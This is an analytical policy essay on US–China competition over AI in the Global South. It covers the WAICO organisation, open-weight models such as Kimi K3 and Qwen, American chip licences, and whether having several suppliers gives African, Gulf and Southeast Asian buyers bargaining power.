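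Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the organisation, known as WAICO, in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined soon afterwards. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia or the UAE, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards. Any state can join, and a council makes the decisions.

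Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the five countries in the new American licence rule, had joined WAICO four months earlier. That is probably a coincidence, because the other two, Singapore and Thailand, are not members, and Kenya and South Africa joined WAICO but were not added to the American list.

So far WAICO has offered more promises than resources. It launched with 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, according to Tsinghua CISS (2026), a research centre in Beijing. If the other 36 members shared them equally, each would get about 140. Plans released at the same conference promised "inclusive access" to computing power, Fudan University reports. In September Xi proposed an open-source AI community to the BRICS group of large emerging economies, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South*.

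China has put much more money into physical infrastructure. In a November 2024 memo, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote that companies such as Huawei and ZTE had provided tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for fibre-optic cables, surveillance cameras and other digital projects abroad. The Social Science Research Council cites estimates that Chinese firms fund ten megawatts of new power capacity in Africa for every one that the United States funds, and do so in 15 countries, compared with three for the United States. Data centres need a lot of electricity, so these older investments also give China influence over AI.

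Chinese companies' open-weight models have spread fastest. The Atlantic Council reported in July 2026 that they accounted for more than 45% of downloads among leading open models by late 2025. Also in July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which was within one generation of the leading American models by independent measures, and released its weights 11 days later.

### Fewer conditions, or different ones

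The main offers differ most in what a country keeps if its relations with the supplier go wrong:

| Offer | What the country gets | Main conditions | What the supplier can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chips | Hardware it can own | Licences in many countries; limits on serving Chinese customers | Future chips |
| American closed models | Access over the internet, for a fee | The company's terms and US government restrictions | All access, at once |
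| American export packages | Chips, software and models, sometimes with loans | Buying from American companies | Online services and future supplies |
| Chinese infrastructure | Networks, data centres and power plants, often with loans | Repayment, and usually Chinese equipment | Maintenance, parts and new loans |
| Open-weight models, Chinese or American | A copy to run and adapt | Usually a permissive licence | Future versions only |

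The US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026, which showed that users of closed models can lose access to them. At the end of that month, Vota (2026) argued in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* for AI that Africans could adapt and run on a worker's phone, where the US government could not turn it off.

Open-weight models come with fewer conditions. 国际在线's *全球媒体聚焦* (2026), a Chinese state radio summary of a New York Times report from Africa, reports that developers compare using a Chinese open-weight model to owning a house and using a closed American one to renting. It adds that Chinese companies give African developers free computing credits and engineering help. A state broadcaster has an incentive to choose the flattering parts, but Human Progress' *China's AI Is Surging Across Africa* quotes a passage from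 the same New York Times report that also contrasts free downloads with paid access.

In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) argues that Chinese companies are repeating Huawei's telecoms strategy by giving away model weights so that they can sell everything around them and "own the dependency". This is a fair warning to a ministry that runs Qwen on Alibaba's cloud, because Alibaba could raise its prices or close the account. It doesn't apply to a university that runs Qwen on its own server. The strategy also isn't unique to China, since Google gives away Gemma and sells cloud computing.

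China attaches different conditions to infrastructure, not fewer. Countries have to repay their loans, and those that have built their networks with Huawei equipment will find it expensive to replace. WAICO's principles include respect for national sovereignty, so it is unlikely to ask members about their elections or courts. This will appeal to dictators, and may also appeal to elected governments tired of foreign advice. SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led technical standards in practice. Doing so would make it easier for them to keep buying from Chinese suppliers.

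Nobody has promised to keep releasing free models. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from releasing their best models openly. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 two months later is evidence against this, but it was one company's decision. A country that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep it forever, but the model may be outdated in two years.

### What African developers choose

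In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment article on AI in Africa, Munga says developers choose models mainly for affordability, access and agency. Agency means being able to change the model and decide where it runs. Munga thinks Washington is so focused on building the most advanced model that it is neglecting the race over whose models the world uses.

The article's evidence on developers' choices comes from press reports, the number of adapted models on Hugging Face, and the Ugandan model Sunflower. The Hugging Face figures cover the whole world and count models rather than users, so they can't show what share of African developers prefer Chinese models. The press interviews explain developers' choices well but can't measure how common those choices are. According to the state radio summary, The New York Times interviewed developers, officials and executives in Kenya, Uganda and other African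 countries. Most wanted a model that ran reliably on limited hardware, and cared more about cost and control of their data than about where the model came from. Lawrence Nderu, a Kenyan computing researcher, also told China Daily (2026) that the main advantage of Chinese open-weight models over closed ones was control.

Sunflower is the most useful case for testing whether relying on a foreign model makes a developer dependent on it. Its developer switched from Alibaba's Qwen to Google's Gemma, which cost about the same to train. Alibaba could not have stopped the switch and Google did not have to approve it, so at least this developer was free to leave the foreign model it had relied on.

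### Whether several suppliers give buyers bargaining power

Sunflower's developer could easily switch to another model, but switching chips is much harder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a health ministry would lose 5 by switching to another model, 20 by moving to another cloud company and 60 by doing without American chips. The model's developer can extract concessions worth at most 5, but whoever controls the chips can extract up to 60, even if ten more companies offer free models. Advanced American chips currently have no good substitute in large quantities, because Huawei makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia does and Chinese companies want most of it.

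In a CSIS analysis from October 2026, Dhanani finds that countries in the Global South are gaining new choices as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer. But counting suppliers overstates how many independent sources a buyer has, because some suppliers depend on the US. The Middle East Institute's *Why the US Should Build Data Centers in Dubai and Riyadh* describes how Saudi Arabia and the UAE hope to provide AI services to Asia and Africa, but expects them to use American technology. A Kenyan company that moved from Microsoft to G42 might get a better price but would still depend on chips that Washington licenses. India's AI programme also relies heavily on American chips.

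Some countries have also divided the work between suppliers instead of making them compete. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* describes how African governments have used American start-ups for new farming technology and Chinese partners for infrastructure, training and applied research. This lets them use the strengths of both. But a government that has one supplier for its software and another for its networks can't easily use one to get better terms from the other.

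The Gulf states are the best evidence that competition helps buyers. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had been building the region's data centres and telecom networks for nearly a decade, and that Washington has used chip sales to win over some Gulf AI companies. The Gulf states had an alternative supplier and got the chips, but they also had money and cheap energy, which most of the Global South lacks. A buyer that drops its Chinese partners to get American chips also loses some of the bargaining power that got it the offer. The Gulf states have kept much of that power so far because the Chinese equipment is still running.

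Southeast Asia has had less success. Lee (2026) describes a "hedging mindset" there and argues that China has the better plan for winning business in the region's developing economies. Malaysia and Indonesia now need licences, so having a Chinese alternative has not been enough to protect them from American restrictions. Their ties to China may even have hurt them, since one reason for the rule was that Chinese companies could rent data centres there.

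Poorer countries might get better access to AI by working together. Vota (2026) argues in *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not* that a single country has no bargaining power with a large cloud company, but 20 negotiating jointly would have some. Sharma and Munga (2026) propose more practical cooperation among developing countries in *South-South AI Collaboration*. Joint buying should work best for cloud services and paid models, which companies want to sell. It would do less to change a rule that the US government considers a matter of national security.

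Joshi (2026) concludes in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, from the experience of India and the UAE, that most countries cannot be completely independent, but they need not depend on the United States or China. The claim that they are dependent is therefore too strong for models and about right for advanced chips. It will become weaker if China starts exporting good chips in large numbers, and stronger if the best open-weight models fall far behind the closed ones.

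### A seller's terms and a leader's terms

The strategy promises that a country with a secure lead will share generously, but no country has yet had such a lead. The United States now has a commercial reason to offer good terms, because a customer it refuses may buy from China. A decisive US lead would remove that reason, and the terms could get worse. But a country made vastly richer by superintelligence could give away far more than one whose companies are fighting over scarce chips. The record of 2025 and 2026 can't show which effect would be stronger.

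The record so far mostly reflects Trump's policies, and the coalition Amodei proposed does not exist. Defenders can fairly say that nobody has tried their plan. Critics can answer that whoever is president when the United States gains the lead will decide what to share, and that the US government has changed its terms for much of the world twice in under two years. The main benefits in Amodei's 2024 essay, such as cures for common diseases, mostly do not exist yet, so the way chips and chatbots have been shared may be a poor guide to how a vaccine would be shared.

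Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the closest example so far of a lead-then-share strategy, though on a small scale. For two months Anthropic decided who could use the model, while everyone else waited. But when Firefox's developers used it to fix their browser, people in Malawi and Peru also got the safer version, without needing access to the model or anyone's approval.
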